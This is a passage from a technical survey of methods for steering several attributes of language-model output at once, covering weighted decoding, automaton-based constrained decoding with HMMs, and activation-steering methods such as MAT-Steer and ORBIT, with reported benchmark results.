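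The main test used two attributes chosen to conflict. One prompt asked Llama2-7b for a slightly negative movie review without threats or profanity, and the other asked for a very positive review. The average score for positive sentiment was 0.556 with Palette, 0.533 with an ordinary weighted sum and 0.442 with a union formula. When a third prompt asked for a child's tone and some negativity, Palette scored about 0.55 and the weighted sum about 0.53.

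These gains are small, and they show only that the positive prompt prevailed. The results for this test include sentiment and perplexity but not toxicity, the other attribute. Changing the ratio between the two strengths from 0.1 to 1 moved the sentiment score by only about two points.

A second experiment tests overlap more directly, using a toxicity prompt that specified the same sentiment as the other prompt. A method that discounts overlap should gain less from this repetition. The positive score rose by 0.19 points with Palette and 0.58 with the weighted sum. This fits the prediction, but both changes are well under one point.

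For single attributes, the best method depended on the model. With Llama2-7b, Palette reduced toxicity from 0.270 to 0.159, more than the older methods did, but PREADD reduced it more with Pythia-12b and MPT-7b.

### ECO and strengths that change with each word

With a fixed strength, the push towards an attribute is equally hard at every word. After "on the other", almost any word except "hand" or "side" sounds wrong, so pushing there can only make the text worse. Where dozens of words would fit, pushing does little harm.

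ECO decoding uses *entropy* to tell these cases apart. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability: it is zero when one token has all of it and highest when all tokens are equally probable. At each step, Shin and colleagues compute the entropy $e$ of the base model's distribution over its top candidates, and of each attribute's scores for the same candidates. Each distribution then gets the exponent

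$$\alpha=1+\frac{1}{1+e}$$

and the attribute exponents are also multiplied by a common strength $\lambda$. A distribution that strongly favors one token gets an exponent near 2, while one with no clear preference gets an exponent closer to 1. So the base model has more influence where grammar leaves little choice, and a classifier has more influence when it clearly prefers one candidate. One sentence in the paper says that higher entropy gets more weight, but the formula does the opposite.

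The idea fits how language models behave. In the small DialoGPT model, entropy averaged 3.0 for prepositions, 4.8 for nouns and 5.0 for adjectives.

The experiments controlled up to two attributes of a chatbot's reply, its emotion and its dialogue act, such as asking a question or making a commitment. ECO was an addition to three existing methods with trained classifiers. These are the accuracies for Llama2-7B with one of them, Director, on MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about hotels, trains and similar services:

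| Control | Emotion correct | Dialogue act correct |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute at a time, fixed strength | 65.7% | 40.9% |
| Both attributes, fixed strength | 59.6% | 23.9% |
| Both attributes, ECO | 65.8% | 28.9% |

Adding a second attribute weakened control of both emotion and dialogue act. ECO recovered all of the loss for emotion but less than a third for dialogue act. The joint pass rate with ECO can't be above 28.9%, since every success needs the right dialogue act. On everyday conversations with a much smaller model, ECO's gains with two attributes ranged from 0.2 to 3 percentage points. Grammar scores hardly changed in either test.

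It is unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting the strength at each word. ECO smooths the probabilities before measuring their entropy, and a temperature setting controls the amount of smoothing. With three candidates, the published formula lets the exponent vary from 1.48 to almost 2 at a temperature of 0.1, but keeps it at about 1.48 at a temperature of 5. Yet in a test with one attribute, accuracy was 82.7% at 0.1 and 83.3% at 5.

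A plain prompt, which needs no classifier or access to the probabilities, also did about as well in one comparison. When Shin and colleagues told Llama2 which emotion to express, 76.3% of its replies were correct, compared with 75.7% for Director with ECO on the same model.

### C3TG, which combines probabilities and then rewrites

ECO adjusts the strengths while the model writes, but it can't correct a finished text. C3TG (Li et al., 2025) adds a revision stage. The method covers 17 attributes of emotion, style, tone and topic, such as joy, humor and courage, and is also designed to keep toxicity low.

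In the first stage, fine-tuned language models each provide a next-token distribution $Q_i$, and the user gives each attribute a weight $\lambda_i$, such as 0.5 for love, 0.3 for courage and 0.2 for formality. C3TG samples from

$$P(x)\propto\prod_i Q_i(x)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda},\qquad \Lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i$$

This is a weighted geometric mean. Because the exponents add up to one, combining two identical distributions gives the same distribution, without the double counting of a plain product. But if two of three equally weighted attributes are nearly the same, together they get two-thirds of the influence. Each new attribute also reduces the share of the others, so with five equally weighted attributes, each has an exponent of only 0.2.

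In the second stage, BERT classifiers score the draft, and a language model rewrites it in up to three rounds. The first round corrects the attributes furthest from their targets, the second balances the rest, and the third makes final adjustments. The program keeps track of progress with the score

$$E(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\lvert C_i(x)-T_i\rvert+\sum_j\beta_j\lvert C_j(x)-C_j(x_{\text{prev}})\rvert$$

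where lower is better. $C_i$ is the classifier's score for an attribute, and $T_i$ is its target. The second sum penalizes changes in attributes that the current round was not supposed to alter. The penalty $\beta_j$ is larger when an attribute is strongly correlated with the one under revision. Suppose a rewrite raises joy from 0.5 to 0.8, and its target is 0.9. With a weight of 1, that lowers the first sum by 0.3. If the rewrite also shifts love by 0.2 and $\beta$ for love is 0.3, the side effect adds 0.06.

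On ROCStories, a dataset of five-sentence stories, the accuracies were:

| Method | Attributes correct |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 89.5% |
| Model arithmetic | 87.5% |
| C3TG, probability stage only | 65.2% |
| C3TG, rewriting stage only | 59.4% |
| C3TG without the side-effect penalty | 78.5% |
| Full C3TG | 90.4% |

The probability stage alone did much worse than a plain prompt, so most of the final accuracy depends on the rewriting. The complete method was less than one point more accurate than the prompt. Human raters scored C3TG and the prompt almost equally on how well the texts matched the requested attributes (4.74 and 4.73 out of 5), but rated C3TG more fluent (4.53 compared with 3.97).

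The case for C3TG is stronger when attributes conflict. Li and colleagues asked for stories with a fear score of 0.7 and a joy score of 1.0. The average distance from the targets was 0.08 with C3TG, 0.19 with the prompt and 0.27 with model arithmetic. C3TG also changed other attributes less, by an average of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the prompt and 0.38 for model arithmetic. However, C3TG rewrites text to bring classifier scores closer to the targets, and Li and colleagues describe the classifiers used for evaluation only as pretrained. If the same classifiers guided the rewriting, the test favors C3TG.

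The toxicity results are inconsistent. For longer stories, the full method has a toxicity of 0.12 in the main results but 0.24 in the comparison of its parts.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and other rewards

Researchers who train chatbots face a similar problem. They want answers that are both helpful and harmless, but people differ on how to balance the two, and training a new model for every balance takes a lot of computation. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes one model for each objective and combines the models' predictions at test time, so changing the balance requires no further training.

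Each model starts from the same reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training raises a reward $R_i$, such as a helpfulness score, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference. For the usual penalty, the KL divergence, the best possible result of this training is known exactly:

$$\pi_i(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R_i(y)/\beta}$$

Here $y$ is a complete response. Raising each model to a weight $w_i$ and multiplying gives

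$$\prod_i\pi_i(y)^{w_i}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\sum_i w_i}\,e^{\sum_i w_iR_i(y)/\beta}$$

If the weights add up to one, the right-hand side is exactly the model that training on the weighted reward $\sum_i w_iR_i$ would produce.

The log-linear combination is therefore optimal provided that the models share the same reference and penalty, each model has reached the optimum for its own reward, the product applies to complete responses, and the user wants a weighted sum of the rewards. Shi and colleagues derive different formulas for other types of penalty.

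They also proved that when the tuned models are imperfect, the combined model falls short of the optimum by at most $2e^{C}L$, where $C$ limits how far the models are from the reference and $L$ is the largest error in the log-probability of any response. These errors can add up across tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token could make $L$ as large as 1 for a 100-token response.

In practice, no program can compare all possible responses, so their method multiplies the next-token probabilities at each step and picks the token with the highest product. This approximation has the same kind of error that Kurennoy and colleagues' Metropolis-Hastings method corrects.

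Dekoninck and colleagues prove that, for a single token, their weighted average of log-probabilities gives the distribution with the smallest weighted total KL divergence from the input distributions. The proof needs no assumptions about rewards or training, but it doesn't show that the finished text will have the requested attributes.

In one experiment by Shi and colleagues, models based on Llama2-7B summarized Reddit posts, with one model tuned for quality and another for faithfulness to the source. Across 11 balances between the two rewards, combining the models' next-token probabilities generally did better than averaging their weights or training on the mixed reward. When helpfulness, harmlessness and humor counted equally, combining probabilities gave an overall reward 12.8% higher than averaging weights did. Training on the mixed reward worked better for harmlessness and humor, however.

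The weights matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues also combined three models tuned for coding, safety and general quality. With about equal weights, the mixture solved 22.0% of coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, it solved 45.1%, compared with 41.7% for the coding model.

Other methods, including *MAVIS* (2025), use *value models* instead of a tuned language model for each objective. A value model predicts from an unfinished text how much reward the finished text will get, so it plays the same role as the attribute score in weighted decoding. In *Merge and Guide* (2025), value models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor learned quickly, while the one for faithfulness needed many more training steps and its accuracy fluctuated more. Faithfulness may be harder to predict because a single wrong name or number later in the text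 can make a summary unfaithful.

The method in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts the weights for each block of text to protect the objective that is performing worst. In tests with up to ten objectives, this gave the worst-performing objective a higher reward than equal weights did, but that reward fell with both methods as the number of objectives increased.

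### Where weighted decoding falls short

All these methods need next-token probabilities, at least for the most likely tokens, so they can't control a model that returns only text. Combining several language models also requires a shared vocabulary. If one model treats "expenditure" as a single token and another splits it into two, the second model has no single next-token probability for the word to multiply by the first model's.

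Choosing the strengths becomes harder with each added attribute. Testing ten strengths for each of five attributes gives 100,000 combinations, and the best one may differ between models and tasks. ECO reduces the choice to one strength shared by all attributes. *MAP*, a method for aligning models with several human values, uses optimization to compute the weights from targets the user sets. It can then apply them at test time by resampling complete outputs.

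Strong control also tends to make the writing worse. Shin and colleagues found that increasing the control strength beyond a certain point raised accuracy but made the text less grammatical. In Dekoninck and colleagues' toxicity test with Pythia-12b, PREADD reduced toxicity from 0.264 to 0.183 but raised perplexity from 22.9 to 32.4.

Of the five attributes in MACSum, topic suits weighted decoding best, because single words indicate it well. Extractiveness is partly suitable, since a program can easily raise the probabilities of words that occur in the source. However, raising them by a fixed amount increases copying without ensuring a specific level, such as 90%.

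Exact length is hard to control this way. Early in a summary, choosing "spending" over "expenditure" barely changes the chance that the text will end at 60 words, so a length scorer would give both words nearly the same score. At the 60th word, the scorer gives stopping a much higher score than continuing, but the model may be in the middle of a sentence. Suppose the base model gives the end token a probability of 0.001, and the length score is 0.9 for stopping and 0.01 for continuing. With a strength of 1, the summary stops there only 8% of the time. Raising the strength to 2 increases this to 89%, but stopping there leaves the sentence unfinished.

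Weighting also allows every requirement to be traded off against the others. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* distinguishes objectives that can be traded off from constraints that must always hold. In a weighted product, a high enough score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. Only a score of exactly zero rules a token out, which amounts to a hard constraint.

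## Which constraints can be guaranteed?

Weighted decoding makes unsuitable tokens less likely, while *constrained decoding* rules them out. At each step, a program gives every token that would break a rule a probability of zero and rescales the other probabilities.

This requires a rule that a program can check one token at a time. The usual tool is a *finite automaton*, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state as it reads each token. Suppose a summary must contain the phrase "budget deficit". Three states are enough:

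| Current state | Next word is "budget" | Next word is "deficit" | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | Half done | Not started | Not started |
| Half done | Half done | Complete | Not started |
| Complete | Complete | Complete | Complete |

The program allows any word in any state but blocks the end token until the automaton reaches "Complete". A real automaton reads tokens, so it needs extra states for words that span several tokens.

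The most common use is for formats that programs use to exchange data, such as JSON. Libraries such as Outlines and XGrammar turn a format into a machine of this kind. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) explains that when the format allows only one continuation, a program can write that text without running the model, so constrained output can take fewer model runs than unconstrained output. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) extends the approach to models that don't write from left to right.

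### Which attributes have an exact rule?

An automaton can easily require or ban words and count up to a limit. It could also enforce extractiveness, if that means the share of summary words that occur in the source. A 60-word summary with 90% extractiveness has six words that aren't in the source. An automaton that counts up to 60 words and up to six new ones needs 427 states (61 × 7), plus more to recognize partly written words.

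Specificity is harder to guarantee, because FLAIR, the program that tags names, uses context. An automaton could count names from a fixed list, but its count might differ from FLAIR's.

There is no exact rule for topic or speaker that could be compiled into an automaton. A required keyword is a poor substitute for a topic, because a summary can fit the topic without using the word, or use the word once and be about something else. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, point out that an automaton can represent any logical constraint on texts of limited length. But without a compact rule for "stays on the topic of the budget", the automaton might have to list acceptable summaries almost one by one.

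### How constraints combine

To enforce two rules together, a program runs both automata side by side and treats each pair of states as a single state. The numbers of states therefore multiply. A counter from 0 to 100 words has 101 states, and each required word has two, missing and present:

| Required words | Combinations of missing and present | States including the counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 |
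| 3 | 8 | 808 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,232 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 103,424 |

A program could avoid this growth by keeping the automata separate and blocking any token that one of them forbids. But then it would not detect the conflict when four required words are still missing and the limit leaves room for only three.

Search methods face the same growth. One version of beam search keeps a separate set of partial texts for every state, so ten required words need 1,024 sets. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) proposes a method whose preparation work still grows exponentially with the number of constraints, but this step doesn't run the language model.

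Even a single rule can need a huge automaton. For example, a rule might require at least one of 20 keywords to occur exactly once. A *deterministic* automaton, which is in one state at a time, must track whether each keyword has occurred zero times, once or more than once, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. A *nondeterministic* automaton can be in several states at once, so it can track each keyword separately, and its size grows only linearly with the number of keywords.

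The difference also matters for ordinary formats such as SQL, a language for database queries. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) built a nondeterministic automaton for SQL with about 32,000 states at the token level, but their computer ran out of memory when they tried to build the deterministic version.

### Dead ends

A text can follow the rules at every step and still have no valid ending within its token limit. In JSON, for example, every opening brace needs a closing one. Ordinary masking allows the model to keep opening braces because a valid ending of some length always exists, but the output is invalid if it reaches the token limit before the braces close.

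Dang and colleagues prevent this by counting backward from the states in which the text may end to find the fewest tokens needed to finish from each state. While the model writes, their program blocks any token that leads to a state with too few tokens left to finish. In tests on function calls, where a model fills in a request to another program, about 95% of JSON outputs were valid with ordinary masking and 100% with the check on remaining tokens. Compared with no constraint, ordinary masking slowed generation by 8%, and masking with the check slowed it by 10%.

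Looking ahead in this way guarantees that the text satisfies the constraints, but not that it makes sense. Suppose a summary of at most 60 words must contain "Bank of England". If the first 57 words don't include it, the program forces the last three words to be "Bank of England", even in the middle of a sentence about something else. In a similar example from Zhang and colleagues, the text had to end with "in the park", and a masking library attached the phrase to unrelated words.

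### How blocking tokens distorts the output

Masking also changes how often the model produces each legal text. Suppose a model writes two-word sentences, and the second word must be "rose". The first word is "Costs" with probability 0.6 or "Sales" with probability 0.4. The probability of "rose" is 0.1 after "Costs" and 0.9 after "Sales".

| Sentence | Base model's probability | Correct share under the rule | Share with masking |
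|---|---|---|---|
| Costs rose | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| Sales rose | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

Both first words are allowed, so masking doesn't change their probabilities. It then forces "rose" after either one. Every output obeys the rule, but the less probable sentence now appears more often.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified and formalized this problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that allowed only five-digit strings starting with 1, plus the string 00000, only 30% of outputs ended in 1. The model chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, which left 00000 as the only legal string.

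As in weighted decoding, the correction multiplies each token's probability by a score. The score, $c$, is the chance that the base model would finish a legal text after that token if it continued without constraints. Park and colleagues call it the *expected future grammaticality*. In the two-word example, it is 0.1 after "Costs" and 0.9 after "Sales". Masking in effect replaces every value above zero with 1.

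Computing $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, and there are far too many. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with masking. After each sample, it records how much probability fell on illegal continuations and lowers its estimates of $c$ accordingly. With enough samples, the outputs follow the correct distribution. However, *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that when most continuations are illegal, ASAp is about as slow as rejection sampling, because the number of errors it has to find grows exponentially with length.

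Sequential Monte Carlo can also correct the distortion, by reweighting several partial texts. A more recent method is to train a small helper in advance. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, had a model write 1,000 unconstrained texts for each grammar and recorded which were legal. The helper learned to estimate $c$ from the next token and the state of the program that checks the grammar. On code and database queries, the helper reduced the KL divergence from the correct output distribution by a factor of up to 113 compared with masking, and added almost no time. Each new grammar needs its own training run.

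### Ctrl-G: estimating the chance of success

Ctrl-G, the method of Zhang and colleagues, estimates $c$ with a second, much simpler language model called a *hidden Markov model* (HMM). An HMM has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it moves to a new state at random and then writes a token, with probabilities that depend only on that state. An HMM writes poor text, but its future output depends only on its current state, so a program can sum over all possible continuations without listing them.

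Before generation, Ctrl-G trains the HMM on text sampled from the base model. The user then specifies the constraints as an automaton, and the program works backward from the last token with the rule

$$B_t(z,s)=\sum_{z'}P(z'\mid z)\sum_x P(x\mid z')\,B_{t+1}(z',s_x)$$

Here $B_t(z,s)$ is the chance that the finished text will meet the constraints if, after $t$ tokens, the HMM is in state $z$ and the automaton is in state $s$. The automaton moves to $s_x$ when it reads token $x$. At the last position, $B$ is 1 if the automaton accepts the text and 0 otherwise. During generation, Ctrl-G uses these values to estimate $c$ for each candidate token and multiplies the estimate by the base model's probability of that token.

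The estimates don't have to be exact to help. In the two-word example, estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.1 and 0.9 would give "Costs rose" 27% of the time, much closer to the correct 14% than masking's 60%. Errors in the HMM affect how natural the text is but don't weaken the guarantee, which comes from the automaton.

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on stories, where a model had to continue a passage or fill a gap in the middle. Some requests specified one to three phrases and a range of lengths up to 32 words. The base model was TULU2-7B, which they had first fine-tuned to continue stories. These are the results when both constraints applied, with quality rated by people from 1 to 5:

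| Task and model | Met both constraints | Quality | Met both, with quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue: TULU2, prompt only | 1% | 3.88 | 1% |
| Continue: GPT-4, prompt only | 59% | 4.26 | 57% |
| Continue: Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.96 | 90% |
| Fill a gap: TULU2, prompt only | 3% | 2.74 | 1% |
| Fill a gap: GPT-4, prompt only | 27% | 3.10 | 14% |
| Fill a gap: Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.59 | 82% |

The constraints reduced the quality of Ctrl-G's output only slightly. Without them, it scored 4.13 for continuations and 3.77 for gaps. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4. For every model, the researchers generated 128 outputs and kept the most probable one, without checking whether it met the constraints. A program that checked GPT-4's outputs would probably have found more that met them.

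The HMM in this test had about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 5 million sampled texts. New constraints need no further training, but the time Ctrl-G adds per token is proportional to the automaton's size. With a 100-word counter, going from three required words to ten would multiply that added time by about 128.

### Larger sets of rules

In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) studied cases where the deterministic automaton becomes too large. Their 500 requests involved up to 20 keywords and rules such as "some keyword must occur an odd number of times". Their method, NFA-LM, also uses an HMM but works with the smaller nondeterministic automaton. It estimates the chance of success from a random sample of legal continuations instead of computing it exactly.

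Apart from GPT-5.6 Luna, all the results below are for Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model. Luna also graded the outputs that met the constraints, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Method | Met the constraint | Seconds per output | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompt only | 61.2% | 1.9 | 2.93 |
| Gemma, prompt only | 45.4% | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| Masking with XGrammar | 100% | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 | 2.71 |
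| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed because it ran out of memory or exceeded the 256-second time limit, not because its outputs broke the rules. Its quality score covers only the requests it finished, which tended to have smaller automata, so the scores don't show that it writes better than NFA-LM.

Masking scored low because of the dead ends described above. In one request, the keyword "uses" had to appear on both sides of "and". With masking, the model wrote a normal sentence, repeated "end" 46 times, and only then added "and uses" to satisfy the rule. NFA-LM worked the second "uses" into the sentence.

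Sun and Meel prove that, with settings they can choose in advance, NFA-LM's estimates are very likely to be within 10% of the HMM's exact values. In the 232 cases where they could compute those values, the largest error was about 0.3%. The proof doesn't cover the difference between the HMM and the language model it imitates.

For formats, an HMM seems to add less. Dang and colleagues combined one with sequential Monte Carlo and got 71.6% of function calls correct, compared with 69.7% for ordinary masking. Both methods used 16 partial texts. Generation with the HMM was 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation, depending on the HMM's size.

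### TRACE: from rules to softer attributes

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, use an HMM to control attributes that have no exact rule, such as toxicity. In place of an automaton, TRACE has a very simple classifier. Each token $x_i$ has a weight $w(x_i)$ between 0 and 1, and the score of a text is the product of its weights:

$$P(a\mid x)=\prod_i w(x_i)$$

For non-toxicity, an insult might have a weight of 0.1 and "the" a weight close to 1. Because a text's score is the product of its tokens' weights, the program can compute the expected score over all the HMM's possible continuations, much as Ctrl-G does with an automaton. To control two attributes, it multiplies each token's two weights.

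Weng and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 large on 7,500 prompts, aiming for text that was both political and non-toxic. An optional setting strengthened the political control:

| Control | Toxicity | Political content | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.169 | 25.7 |
| Non-toxic only | 0.186 | 0.168 | 27.3 |
| Political only, stronger setting | 0.371 | 0.506 | 32.5 |
| Both | 0.190 | 0.344 | 29.7 |
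| Both, stronger political setting | 0.187 | 0.516 | 32.8 |

Adding the second attribute hardly weakened control of the first. The strongest combination raised perplexity by 27%, and the political control caused nearly all of that increase. This was a fairly easy pair, however, since Weng and colleagues found no significant conflict between the two attributes in the dataset.

Generating text with TRACE takes about 1.1 times as long as ordinary generation. Preparing the HMM for GPT-2 large took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, but the same HMM can be reused for every attribute. Given labelled examples, training the weights for a new attribute takes about ten seconds or less.

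Unlike an automaton, the weights can't guarantee that the output meets a constraint. They also ignore word order and context, so "kill" has the same weight in "kill the engine" as in a threat. A neural classifier matched the toxicity labels far more closely, with a cross-entropy error of 0.007 compared with 0.386 for the weights. The weights would be little use for selecting what the finance director said for a summary, because a word has the same weight whoever said it.

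## Can several attributes be steered through a model's internal activations?

Constrained and weighted decoding adjust the next-token distribution after the model has computed it. *Activation steering*, like PPLM, changes the activations from which the model computes that distribution. Newer methods usually compute one direction per attribute in advance and add it to the activations while the model writes, whereas PPLM works out a new adjustment at every token.

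### The residual stream and steering vectors

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model stores what it has computed about the token in one vector, the *residual stream*, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into the next-token distribution. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, a change made at one layer usually carries through to later ones.

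A *steering vector* is a direction in this stream that goes with an attribute. To find one for brevity, a researcher collects many requests and writes each in two versions, with and without "The answer should be brief". The model reads both versions, and a program records the residual stream at the last token of each. The steering vector is the average difference:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i\right)$$

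Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for request $i$ with the instruction, and $h_i$ is the activation without it. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual requests. The calculation only requires running the model on examples, without any training.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built such vectors for instructions about format, such as writing only in lowercase or in a particular language. When the prompt didn't contain the instruction, adding the vector raised compliance from about 10% to about 30% across four models. When the prompt did contain it, compliance was already between 60% and 90%, and steering noticeably improved it in only two of the models.

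The simplest way to steer several attributes is to add their vectors:

$$h'=h+\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the control strength for attribute $i$, and a negative value steers the output away from the attribute. The addition takes almost no time, but it requires access to the activations, so it doesn't work with a model that returns only text.

### How added vectors interfere

Two steering vectors interfere when they point partly in the same direction or partly in opposite directions. The *cosine* of the angle between them measures how closely their directions align. It is 1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions, and 0 for vectors at right angles, which are called *orthogonal*.

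Suppose the vectors for "formal" and "expert" both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. A push of 1 along "formal" then also moves the activation 0.6 along "expert":

| Push along "formal" | Push along "expert" | Movement along "formal" | Movement along "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Pushing toward both attributes at once moves the activation too far, while pushing toward formal text that doesn't sound expert cancels more than half of each push. A program can compensate by changing the size of the pushes. In the second case, pushes of 2.5 and −2.5 move the activation by exactly 1 along the formality vector and −1 along the expertise vector, but they shift it 2.2 units in total, twice as far as it takes to move by 1 along both. Large shifts can make the text repetitive or meaningless because the later layers receive vectors unlike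 those in ordinary use.

Overlaps of this size occur in practice. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the vectors for five conversational tones in the middle of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic" and −0.45 between "concise" and "expert", so steering toward a concise answer also steers away from an expert one. Vectors can also differ in length. At one layer, their longest personality-trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate the sum unless the program rescaled them.

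### Does plain addition work?

Published results appear to conflict. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) tested five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, including agreeableness, wealth seeking and myopia, the preference for immediate rewards. The model answered two-option questions and was scored on the share of answers that matched the behaviour. When the steering vectors were applied one at a time, four of the five worked, but the vector for sycophancy about politics had little effect.

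They then merged the five vectors into one and applied it at a single layer. They tried eight versions, varying whether they summed or averaged the vectors, whether they weighted them, and whether they added or subtracted the result. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Some versions moved a behaviour the wrong way, and others made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

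Stolfo and colleagues kept the vectors separate, adding each one to Phi-3 at the layer where it had worked best alone. They paired instructions about format with instructions about length, and writing in lowercase with excluding a keyword. Compliance with both instructions improved in each pair. The test was small and used only one model, and they expected conflicting instructions to cause more trouble.

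Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested four models in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* and concluded that plain addition works if each vector has its own layer and strength. Their results for language and conciseness are less encouraging. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6. They scored the output on whether it was in the requested language, how much shorter it was than an unsteered answer, and whether it was relevant.

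They combined the three scores with a *harmonic mean*, which falls sharply if any one is low. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, it is 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.7. On this measure, steering generally scored below a prompt that asked for a short answer in that language. Results also varied widely between languages. Llama-3.1-8B did worst and Qwen2.5-14B best.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments that failed merged the vectors at one layer, while the more successful ones kept them separate. Van der Weij and colleagues also tried adding each of the five behaviours' vectors at a different layer, from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth seeking then responded about as well as they had alone, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and unreliably. They called the approach promising. Tuning might have improved the results, since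 they used the same strength for all five vectors and assigned the layers in sequence instead of choosing the best layer for each.

Adding vectors at separate layers doesn't remove the overlap between them, since a vector added at layer 6 is normally still in the residual stream at layer 14. Using separate layers probably helps because each vector can be added where the model responds to it. The choice of layer can have a large effect. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward humour and sycophancy by plain addition, the average score was 0.7 out of 10 at layers 4 and 28 and 6.1 at layer 16. But at layer 16 the coherence score fell to 50 out of 100, and much of the text was gibberish.

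### MAT-Steer: a trained gate for each attribute

Plain addition pushes every token equally, including tokens that need no correction. MAT-Steer, the method of Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, gives each attribute a *gate* that decides how strongly to push at each token:

$$h'=h+\sum_t G_t(h)\,\theta_t,\qquad G_t(h)=\sigma(w_t\cdot h+b_t)$$

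The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so $G_t$ is close to 0 where attribute $t$ needs no change. The method then rescales $h'$ to the original length of $h$.

MAT-Steer learns both the steering vectors $\theta_t$ and the gates from labelled examples. The training objective brings the activations of undesirable text closer to those of desirable text and includes three penalties. The first keeps the gates closed on text that is already good, and a *sparsity* penalty keeps most gates closed on the rest. An *orthogonality* penalty adds up the squared cosines between the steering vectors, which discourages overlap without forbidding it.

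The main test used three sets of multiple-choice questions, one each for truthfulness, toxicity and social bias. With Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias. The best earlier steering method reached 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1%. Steering for three attributes therefore improved each of them, but the results don't show that a single answer had all three, because each question set tests only one attribute.

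The gates worked as intended. On toxic sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates averaged 0.14. On neutral sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.08.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed one part at a time and measured accuracy on truthfulness:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full MAT-Steer | 61.94% |
| Without rescaling | 59.88% |
| Without the orthogonality penalty | 59.69% |
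| Without the sparsity penalty | 58.08% |
| Without the penalty for changing good text | 57.37% |

Orthogonality helped, but knowing when not to intervene helped more.

### K-Steering: gradients through a classifier

A fixed vector pushes every activation in the same direction. K-Steering, which Ghasemi and colleagues describe and retest, adapts the direction to the current activation. It trains a small neural network to recognize the attributes from the activations. At each token, it follows the gradient of this classifier to move the activation toward higher scores for the requested attributes. The direction varies with the activation because the classifier is non-linear.

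K-Steering uses a similar principle to PPLM but backpropagates only through its small classifier. A new set of attributes requires a new training run. In tests by Ghasemi and colleagues, K-Steering had little effect when steering two or more attributes at once. With two personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B, for example, it raised the average score from 1.76 to 1.87 out of 10. However, the researchers were testing it as a competitor to their own method and used only one gradient step per token.

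### ORBIT: rotating instead of adding

ORBIT, published in June 2026, needs no trained helper. It uses contrasting examples to find the attribute directions and then changes the direction of an activation without changing its length. At each token, it works as follows:

1. **Split.** The program separates the activation into a part that lies among the attribute directions and a remainder, which it leaves alone.
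2. **Gate.** It checks the activation's position along each attribute direction. A negative position means the activation points away from the attribute, which then gets a weight equal to the size of that position. Attributes with positive positions get a weight of zero.
3. **Aim.** It adds up the attribute directions with these weights to get a target direction.
4. **Rotate.** It turns the first part to point along the target, keeps its length, and adds the remainder back.

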